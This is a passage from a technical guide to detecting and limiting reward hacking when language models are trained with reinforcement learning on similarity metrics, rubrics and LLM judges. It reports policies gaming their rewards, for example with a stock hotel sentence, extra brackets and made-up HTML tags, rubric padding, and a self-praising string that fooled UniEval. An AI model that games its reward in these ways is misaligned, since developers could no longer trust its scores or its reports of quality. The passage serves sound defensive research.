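Datasets with two human versions of each text already contain such paraphrases. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used one human translation as the reference and the other as the good output, then damaged the good output in various ways to make the bad ones. Language models can also write the bad versions. *AutoMetrics* (2025) includes a prompt for degrading an output in a chosen respect, either subtly or obviously. Subtle changes are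 more useful here, such as the change from "opt out" to "opt in" in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026).

Choosing the fixed string takes more thought, because most strings won't fool the metric. Stock phrases from the policy's own training data, like the hotel sentence that fooled BLEURT, are good candidates. Another way to find candidates is to score some of the policy's outputs against references for other prompts and keep the outputs with the highest average score.

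For pictures, the equivalent probes include a blank canvas and a picture with the prompt written on it. For agents, they include recordings played backwards or cut short. The game-playing reward models still gave these altered recordings high scores.

### Counting failures by type

The metric passes on a reference only if the paraphrase outscores every bad probe. The developer counts failures separately for each type of probe, because an overall pass rate of 95% could hide failures on most of the reordering probes. Even if the metric fails none of 100 reordering probes, its true failure rate on such probes could be about 3%.

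He et al. used a more lenient rule, under which a metric fails only if the damaged texts score at least as high on average as the good ones. Even so, several popular metrics failed. BERTScore's precision and F1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L failed on truncated text, and every version of BARTScore failed on repetition. He et al. also suggest varying the amount of damage and checking that a text with 20% cut off scores below one with 10% cut off. *HoWToBench* (2026) similarly found BLEU and BLEURT vulnerable to dropped or repeated passages and changes of genre.

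The position of an error can matter as much as its type. MAUVE, a metric that compares a set of outputs with a set of human texts, originally used embeddings from the language model GPT-2. When He and colleagues replaced ten tokens at the start of each text with random ones, the score fell by only 1.3%, but it fell by 99.4% when they did the same at the end. With embeddings from another model, RoBERTa, the score fell by about 96% in both cases. A developer who tested errors only in the last sentence would not have discovered that the GPT-2 version barely penalized errors at the start.

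The result of a fixed-string test also depends on the string's wording. UniEval scores a summary by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about it. He et al. replaced every summary with the same string, which said that yes, this was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. It averaged 0.905, while human summaries averaged 0.864. A shorter string that only called the summary "really good" scored 0.838, so a test using that string alone would have missed the problem. ROUGE-L gave the two strings 0.126 and 0.098, against 0.286 for the human summaries, so a second metric that takes little compute can catch this particular exploit.

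A larger reward model can do worse than a smaller one on some tests. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues tested two reward models trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The larger one preferred the original summary to a version with the people's roles reversed in 97.4% of cases. But it preferred a post's title to the same title written twice in only 58.4% of cases, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model.

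### Measuring the signal on the policy's own samples

One policy's outputs for the same prompt usually differ from each other less than a paraphrase differs from a keyword list. The developer therefore samples several outputs for each of a few hundred prompts, scores them, and computes the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt.

When the spread of rewards within a group is very small, an algorithm that divides by it magnifies noise, and one that doesn't learns slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward with low variance under the starting policy improves that policy slowly, even if it ranks outputs accurately. The spread can differ between policies, so the developer has to measure it on the policy that will be trained. The developer can then compare it with the difference in score between two equally good paraphrases of each reference. If the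 paraphrases typically differ more than the outputs in a group do, the ranking within groups may mostly reflect wording.

Some groups will have no spread in their scores. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) scored outputs against a list of criteria, and in 24.5% of the groups, every output received the same score, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. The average spread also shrank during training, so a metric that barely separates outputs at the start will probably separate them even less later.

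A wide spread is not evidence of a good reward either. *EmoReward* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every score can raise the spread relative to the average while leaving GRPO's advantages unchanged. Guo and colleagues, who trained the chest X-ray model on BLEU-4, sampled four reports for each of 2,130 images and found that CheXpert F1 scores varied much more than a developer would want, both before and after training. They blame this variance for the collapse of training on CheXpert F1. However, their algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the spread alone can't explain the collapse. Jumps in score that did not reflect report quality may have mattered more.

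The developer also needs to know whether the metric favours the right samples. Guo and colleagues checked BLEU-4 against CheXpert F1 with two measures. Suppose there are N prompts with G samples each, and sample j for prompt i has the advantage $a_{ij}$ under BLEU-4 and $b_{ij}$ under CheXpert F1. Sign consistency is the share of samples whose two advantages have the same sign:

$$P_{\text{sign}} = \frac{1}{NG}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[\operatorname{sgn} a_{ij} = \operatorname{sgn} b_{ij}]$$

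Top-1 consistency is the share of prompts for which both metrics pick the same best sample:

$$P_{\text{top1}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[\operatorname{argmax}_j a_{ij} = \operatorname{argmax}_j b_{ij}]$$

Suppose four reports score 0.10, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.22 on BLEU, and 0.40, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.70 on CheXpert F1. On both metrics, the first two reports score below average and the last two score above it, so sign consistency is perfect. But the fourth report scores highest on BLEU, while the third scores highest on CheXpert F1.

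| Measure | Before training | After training on BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign consistency | 0.756 | 0.805 |
| Top-1 consistency | 0.619 | 0.782 |

With four samples and no ties, two unrelated metrics would pick the same best report 25% of the time, so 0.619 is a strong result, and the later gain in CheXpert F1 supported it. Guo and colleagues attribute the rise after training to a closer link between good wording and correct diagnosis. The rise could also come from more uniform outputs, which trained policies often write. If all four reports are identical, both metrics tie, and a program that takes the first of the tied reports counts this as agreement. Developers should leave out such groups or report them separately.

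CheXpert makes mistakes, so a reward that agrees with it may still disagree with a radiologist. Where no reliable automatic measure exists, people can rank the samples for a smaller number of prompts. The reward may agree poorly with their rankings. *In the Blind* (2026) compared three learned translation metrics with human preferences between translations of the same text, and each metric agreed with people on only 56–58% of pairs. BLEU agreed with Chatbot Arena users up to 74% of the time, but that test compared answers from different models, which tend to be easier to tell apart than samples from one policy.

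A metric's agreement with human raters can also decline as the policy improves. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs of summaries written by a supervised model, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs from a model trained on human feedback. Part of the decline came from harder comparisons, since the raters' agreement with each other also fell, from about 71% to 60%.

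### Picking the best of n samples

The last test optimizes the metric without training the model. For each prompt, the developer samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-n. People or a trusted measure then rate the selected outputs as n increases. If the ratings stop rising while the score continues to climb, the procedure has started to select outputs that the metric overrates.

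The usual measure of how far this moves the policy is the KL divergence, the quantity that a KL penalty charges for. Let u be the share of the policy's outputs that score below a given sample. For one random sample, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has the density $n u^{n-1}$, which gives

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

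This is about 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,024, so each further increase requires many more samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound and not always the exact value. If a policy has only two equally likely outputs, the true KL can't exceed 0.69 however large n is. The formula is close when the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates, as with most long texts.

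In the classic version of this test, Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, picked the best by ROUGE or by one of three reward models, and had people compare the picks with human summaries. As the number of samples grew, the quality of ROUGE's picks peaked earlier than that of any reward model's picks, and at a substantially lower level. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling the ROUGE scores without changing their order would not have changed the result.

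A more recent test had a better outcome, at least for one language pair. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 1,024 translations per sentence from Qwen2.5 models and picked the best with CometKiwi, a learned metric that compares a translation with its source instead of a reference. Four bilingual annotators rated the English–Japanese picks on 50 text segments per model. The human reference translations averaged 73.5.

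| Model size (parameters) | Rating at n = 1 | Rating at n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The metric clearly helped, even under this much selection. But the annotators rated only the two extremes, so their ratings can't show whether quality peaked somewhere in between. Averaged over six high-resource language pairs, BLEU rose until n reached about 16 to 32 and then declined slightly. The decline could mean that the translations were still good but moved away from the reference's wording, or that quality fell slightly. Rating the picks at n = 16 and n = 64 as well would help distinguish these explanations.

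For English–Icelandic, the picks increasingly contained Chinese as n grew, yet every learned metric in the study scored them higher. In one example, the CometKiwi score rose from 0.30 at n = 1 to 0.80 at n = 1,024, where the pick was almost entirely Chinese. Scores on a character-overlap metric fell sharply for all but the largest model. There were no human ratings for Icelandic, but Chinese is clearly the wrong language. The learned metrics used for checking failed in the same way as the one used for picking, so the trusted measure should work differently from the metric under test. A developer who finds such a failure can add it to the probes, in this case as a correct translation into the wrong language.

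People should also look at the picks as a set, because each picture may look fine on its own even when the set lacks variety. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of given object classes and kept those that CLIP or DINO classifiers scored highest. A standard quality score improved, but the pictures became less varied as the search grew.

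Wang and colleagues, whose reward compares the real instruction with one that a small model guesses from the response, ran similar tests on their metric. When they inserted misleading text into bad responses, including paraphrases of the instruction itself, the reward became less accurate but still did better than asking the same models to judge the responses. It also did better at choosing among up to 16 responses. When they used it in GRPO, the policy's average over five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.6 or 64.9, depending on which model made the guesses.

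### What training can reach and sampling cannot

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely. If the policy writes something once in a million samples, best-of-1,024 will select it for at most about one prompt in a thousand. Training has no such limit, because each update builds on the previous one. Before this training, a translation model would hardly ever answer an unrelated sentence with a remark about a hotel, so BLEURT might well have passed a best-of-n test. The probes would have revealed the problem only if someone had thought to include a similar sentence.

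The KL values from best-of-n don't transfer directly to training either. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-n and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, but PPO had a higher KL from the starting model. The reward level at which ratings stop improving is therefore a better guide to training than the KL at that point.

Tan and colleagues also compared selection with training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with a larger version of CometKiwi as the reward, then tested them on English–Chinese translation. Scores closer to zero are better on MetricX, while higher scores are better on XCOMET, another learned metric.

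| Model and method | BLEU | MetricX | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, one sample | 30.4 | −3.50 | 70.9 |
| 3 billion, best of 1,024 | 31.7 | −2.58 | 77.7 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 22.9 | −3.97 | 69.8 |
| 7 billion, one sample | 35.2 | −3.10 | 73.6 |
| 7 billion, best of 1,024 | 35.4 | −2.31 | 79.1 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 27.8 | −2.43 | 78.0 |

The comparison is inexact, because the two methods used different versions of the metric and the trained models may have started from a different version of Qwen2.5. For the 7-billion-parameter model, some of the drop in BLEU may also come from harmless rewording, since the learned metrics improved. But the smaller model got worse on all three measures after training, even though picking the best of 1,024 samples had improved all three.

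## Limiting and monitoring training, and deciding when to replace the metric

Tests before training can miss exploits, so the developer also has to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, watch for signs of gaming, and stop training or change the reward when those signs appear.

### What a KL penalty can hold back

The usual limit is a KL penalty. If π₀ is the starting model and r(y) is the reward for output y, training with the penalty maximizes

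$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where the sum is the KL divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, so the derivative r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) has the same value for every output. Solving for π(y) gives

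$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Z cancels when one divides the probabilities of two outputs for the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose a degenerate output is one-millionth as likely as a normal one under the starting model, but the metric gives it 0.5 more reward.

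| β | Odds of the degenerate output against the normal one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00015 |
| 0.05 | 0.022 |
| 0.03 | 17 |
| 0.02 | 72,000 |

The two are equally likely when β is about 0.036. A developer can rarely work out this threshold in advance, because it depends on how often the starting model writes an exploit that nobody has seen yet.

The formula describes the policy at the end of training. Before that, the policy has to sample the degenerate output to learn from it, so a penalty with a small β may only delay the gaming. A large β can keep the output rare permanently, but it limits useful changes just as much. For example, if an excellent translation starts out a millionth as likely as a normal one and earns 0.5 more reward, it also ends up with odds of 0.00015 at a β of 0.1.

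GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which changes the effective strength of the penalty. If that standard deviation is typically 0.2, the division multiplies the differences between rewards by five, so a β of 0.1 acts roughly like a β of 0.02. In the example, that is enough to make the degenerate output dominate. If the spread shrinks further during training, the same β restrains the policy even less.

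Most similarity scores have a fixed range, which limits how far training can shift the odds between two outputs. With scores between 0 and 1 and no normalization, those odds can grow by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at a β of 0.1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that a KL penalty can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. Errors in BLEU and cosine similarity can't be unlimited in size, but errors in a learned score without an upper limit might be.

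When a gamed output and an honest one get the same score, the exponential factor is the same for both. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the penalty then keeps their ratio on each prompt where it was in the starting model. The gamed share of all passes can still rise. Suppose the starting model passes an easy prompt 80% of the time, with 1% of those passes gamed, and a hard prompt 2% of the time, with half of those gamed. About 2% of all passes are gamed at first. After training raises both pass rates to nearly 100%, about a quarter are, although the ratio has not changed on either prompt.

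The penalty also does little about faults the starting model already has. That may be why a stronger penalty did not stop the BLEURT-trained translator from repeating itself on long texts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a very weak penalty (a very small β) makes a policy concentrate on fewer and fewer accepted outputs.

### Moving the starting point

A KL penalty measured against a fixed starting model grows as the policy improves, because even good changes take the policy further from that model. Guo and colleagues therefore updated the reference model during training in REVA-PO, the method for chest X-ray reports. After each pass through the data, they scored the policy on validation reports and saved the best version so far. At fixed intervals, they reset both the policy and the reference model to that version, which returned the KL divergence to zero.

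| Training with BLEU-4 as the reward | BLEU-4 | CheXpert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.118 | 0.474 | 0.220 |
| Full method | 0.143 | 0.506 | 0.246 |
| Same penalty for every report | 0.138 | 0.484 | 0.239 |
| No resets | 0.134 | 0.481 | 0.241 |
| No KL penalty | 0.132 | 0.463 | 0.235 |

Training collapsed after about 6,000 steps without resets, and early without the penalty. In the run without the penalty, the reward itself fell towards zero, so that collapse was instability rather than gaming. The experiment shows that resets can keep a long run going, but it is weaker evidence that they prevent a policy from exploiting BLEU.

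Resets alone would make gaming easier. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each round of training reaches its optimum, k rounds have the same result as one round with β divided by k. Five rounds at a β of 0.1 are therefore equivalent to one round at 0.02, which raises the odds of the degenerate output in the example from 0.00015 to 72,000. The protection in REVA-PO comes from choosing the checkpoint by validation score. That score averages BLEU and other language metrics with a weighted RadGraph F1, so it is only partly independent of the reward.

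REVA-PO also varies the penalty between reports, relaxing it for those that score above their group's average, particularly where the reference model's predictions were uncertain. This encourages discovery, but it would also relax the penalty for a degenerate report that the metric scores too highly.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this in image generation by penalizing only pictures with suspicious rewards. For each picture, it computes the share of the batch that the picture beats on the training reward and subtracts the average share that the picture beats on two other reward models. A large difference suggests that the training reward is too high. The paper reports that penalizing the most suspicious 10% or so was enough to prevent gaming. But one of the two checking models is the aesthetic score, which is poor at spotting visible defects, so some malformed pictures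 may escape the penalty.

### Avoiding narrow peaks

Ackermann and colleagues also propose replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularization. If J is the expected reward, training maximizes

$$J - \gamma \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

where the gradient ∇J measures how sharply the reward changes when the model's parameters change slightly, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that gamed rewards often sit on narrow peaks. An odd arrangement of brackets may win full marks from a judge while a slightly different one wins nothing, whereas a correct answer should keep its score when the wording changes.

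In practice, the algorithm computes the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once after a small step in the direction of the gradient, and uses the difference to steer towards flatter regions. In one experiment, each update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, which added little to the total time because generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics with two rewards. One was a rule that checked the answer and its format. The other was a 1-to-5 score from a small language model that could see the correct answer. The table gives true accuracy for policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

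| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No limit | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a limit on training, the policy learned to raise its score from the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. Gradient regularization prevented most of the damage and outperformed the KL penalty in every column of the results table.

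Another group's results were less encouraging. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics prompts that contained a loophole and measured the true reward on prompts without it (*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). After one pass through the data, the true reward was 0.39 with gradient regularization and 0.19 with ordinary training. After two passes, it was zero with both methods.

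Their own method first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which its parameters move. During reinforcement learning, it discards the parts of each update that lie outside those directions. The true reward was still 0.51 to 0.53 after two passes. The method needs clean training data. The study is preliminary and covers only one model and one loophole, but it shows that gradient regularization can merely postpone gaming.

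Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization could also favour a broad plateau of wrong outputs. BLEURT's hotel sentence may be an example, since the policy converged on more than one version of it, but nobody appears to have tested the method on that case.

### Penalizing changes in the states an agent visits

A KL penalty usually compares the actions that two policies choose in each state. This can miss gaming by agents, because small changes in action may add up to a very different situation. In one simulation from Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy gives insulin to diabetes patients under a proxy reward that overweights the cost of insulin. It learns to give slightly less than the base policy at each step. The two policies' actions stay close, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

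They therefore penalize changes in the occupancy measure μ, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Their measure of change is the χ² divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\Vert\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1$$

The χ² divergence increases much more than the KL divergence when the trained policy shows behaviour that the base policy almost never shows. If an action's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, that action adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence but 100 to the χ² divergence.

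The penalty comes with a guarantee. If the proxy has correlation r with the true reward under the base policy, and the new policy improves the proxy by g standard deviations, then the true reward improves by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

standard deviations. With r = 0.8, g = 2 and χ² = 4, the true reward must rise by at least one standard deviation. If the same gain in the proxy requires a χ² of 25, the bound is −1.25 and guarantees no improvement. A developer would have to estimate r from a sample of the base policy's behaviour with known true rewards.

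Computing χ² directly is impractical, so the algorithm trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimates the divergence from that network's output. The table gives the true reward for each kind of penalty at its best strength.

| Training | Glucose | Traffic | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
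| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 |

The KL penalty prevented the disasters but brought no real improvement in two of the three environments. The penalty strength in the comparison was chosen using the true reward, which a developer normally can't measure on every run. The method also needs a sensible base policy, so it would not suit a robot that starts from random movements. For a language model that writes a single answer, the distinction between actions and states disappears, leaving only the choice between χ² and KL. In that setting, the χ² penalty scored slightly higher than KL (16.94 against 16.81), compared with a base score of 16.37.

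### What to watch during training

Even with these limits, the developer still needs to check the outputs. At regular intervals, the developer should generate outputs for the same held-out prompts and record the reward, a held-out metric, average length, repetition within outputs, and the share of outputs that are nearly identical. Each measurement helps detect a different failure. Tracking length would have shown that the X-ray reports were shrinking to less than half their size, and counting repeated words would have revealed the problem with the captions trained on CLIP.

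For identical outputs, a useful summary is the entropy that Yan and colleagues measured:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the test set with output i. The count should ignore capitals and punctuation, or it will treat the two most common versions of the hotel sentence as different outputs. Some tasks have few legitimate answers, so the figure to compare with is the entropy of the references.

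A rise in the size of the gradient may also warn of gaming. Ackermann and colleagues saw such a rise just as gaming began in the mathematics runs with a language model as judge. The algorithm computes the gradient anyway, so recording its size takes almost no effort.

The clearest sign that a model is gaming the metric is a reward that keeps rising after held-out quality has levelled off or started to fall. One bad measurement may be noise, but if the pattern persists over several checkpoints, the developer should stop training, read samples from before and after it began, and return to the checkpoint with the highest held-out quality.

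### Choosing a held-out metric

A held-out metric can share the reward's mistakes. Yan and colleagues compared how metrics rose and fell together during training for translation into English. BERTScore and BLEURT, both built on the language model BERT, were more closely correlated than most other pairs, as were COMET and UniTE, both built on XLM-RoBERTa. For translation out of English, the correlation between BERTScore and BLEURT was still 0.82. BERTScore did fall sharply when BLEURT training collapsed, so metrics that share a network don't fail on all the same outputs. But agreement between them is weak evidence that quality has improved.

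In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found the same problem without reinforcement learning. They generated 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence and used COMET to pick the one most similar to the rest. The COMET score rose from 87.2 with ordinary decoding to 88.4, and scores on three other learned metrics also improved, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. In a related comparison with human ratings, COMET overestimated the quality of translations it had helped select.

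COMET and a character-overlap metric still agreed on the direction of change for about 63% of individual sentences, so a minority of sentences caused the disagreement in the averages. A developer should read those sentences first.

BLEU or another word-overlap metric is a good check on a policy trained on a neural metric because it works differently. But a fall in BLEU may only reflect harmless rewording, so people still have to judge a sample. Developers should also avoid using the held-out metric for anything else. Pombal and colleagues found that models scored higher on a metric that had been used to filter their training data, so even indirect use can make a metric less reliable as a check. Developers can reasonably choose checkpoints by the held-out metric, but they then need another measure for the final evaluation.

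### Three measures of gaming

Averages can also hide gaming when some outputs improve and others get worse. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compare each trained model with the supervised model it started from, on the same prompts, and use a stronger model as the judge. They define three measures:

- The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained model's outputs that the judge classifies as gamed.
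- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, counted only over prompts where the trained model's output earned more reward than the supervised model's.
- The reward–oracle gap is the average change in the judge's quality score, on a scale from 0 to 10. Despite its name, it does not subtract the reward.

Suppose the judge flags 300 of 1,000 outputs as gamed, including 180 of the 400 for prompts where the reward rose. The rate of gaming is 30% overall and 45% where the reward rose, so the gains in reward are concentrated on gamed outputs. Yao and colleagues conclude from such cases that training creates new failures. The measure doesn't fully establish this, because it doesn't check whether the supervised model's output was already gamed. Comparing the judge's verdicts on both models' outputs for each prompt would show whether the failure was new.

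Qwen3-VL models were trained to answer or refuse when given a picture and a question, depending on whether the request was risky. The first reward scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. The second also compared keywords with a reference answer, and the third added keywords for what was visible in the picture. The table gives the reward hacking rate by number of parameters.

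| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Plus reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Plus visual keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Rewarding matches to the reference answer helped at every model size, and using a larger model also helped. With this reward, the largest model's average quality rose by 0.22 points, but its output was worse than the supervised model's on 26.4% of prompts. Adding visual keywords to the reward made gaming more common, because a policy can mention objects without using them in its reasoning.

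When a vision-language model checked the visual evidence instead, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the more reliable check. But that test used questions about charts, so the task changed along with the check. They also used the checking model for evaluation, which may have favoured the policy trained on it.

### Replacing the metric with tests

A length penalty or a grammar reward may be enough if the policy exploits one well-defined gap in the metric. If each fix leads to another exploit, or if good outputs keep scoring below bad ones, the developer should consider a different reward.

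The best replacement is usually a program that checks the result, where such a check is possible. In the mathematics experiment of Ackermann and colleagues, the larger model trained without a limit did well under the exact rule but collapsed under the judge. For code, any patch that works can pass the tests, even if it shares little text with the reference patch.

Tests can have loopholes too. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to exploit a loophole during ordinary training, which raised its reward to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. Developers who switch to tests should keep some of them out of training and check that the prompt does not give away the answer.

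### Replacing the metric with a rubric

Many tasks have no executable test, such as answering a medical question in prose. Developers increasingly use rubrics for them. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, for example that the answer names a certain drug interaction. A language model, the verifier, decides which criteria the output meets. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

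$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion k and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier considers it met and 0 otherwise.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubric-based rewards. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in the others. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 76–83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92%. The panel played no part in training.

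The design separates two reasons why a rubric score can differ from an answer's quality. The verifier may credit criteria that the answer does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. To measure verifier errors, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the policy had learned to satisfy since the previous checkpoint were rejected by all three panel members.

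| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, most of the later gains were therefore false. Its typical errors were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or treating something as stated when the answer only implied it. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving.

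The second problem remained even with the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that, as with recall rewards, the policy could raise its score by adding facts, disclaimers and formatting, with little penalty for surplus text. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or things it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by training on rubrics with more negative criteria, and they ran each setting only once. Other work on rubric rewards, including *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward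 Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also describes policies that exploit a judge's bias toward flattery, self-praise and long answers.

Calling three large models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a stopping signal that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers per prompt, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as training teaches the policy what the rubric rewards. This gap tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The signal helps decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

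### Matching the reward to the task

| Reward | Cost | Number of good answers | What the developer must be able to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference | Low once references exist | Few, or many that resemble each other | Whether closeness still tracks quality |
| Executable tests | Building and running an environment | Any number | The result, by program |
| Rubric and verifier | Writing criteria, plus model calls for every output | Many | Individual points, by a reliable model |

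Similarity rewards make the most sense when good outputs look alike, as with radiology reports full of stock sentences or code that must redraw a given chart. They also suit early training, when the policy's faults are large and even a coarse metric can rank its outputs. Once held-out quality stops rising, more training on the same metric mainly increases the risk of gaming.

Tests are worth their higher cost when many different answers are correct and a program can recognize them. Rubrics suit open-ended tasks where no program can recognize a correct answer but a strong model can check particular points. Weak verifiers remain common partly because GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run than GPT-4o-mini, but a cheap verifier can waste the whole training run. Before choosing one, the developer can compare its judgments with a stronger panel's on a sample of outputs. In the study by Mahmoud and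 colleagues, one candidate verifier wrongly credited 37% of medical criteria.

A developer who switches the reward from a similarity score to tests or a rubric can keep the similarity score as a held-out metric. BLEU, for example, takes almost no compute. It also has different weaknesses from a language model that checks criteria, so a sudden drop in BLEU is a good reason to read the outputs.
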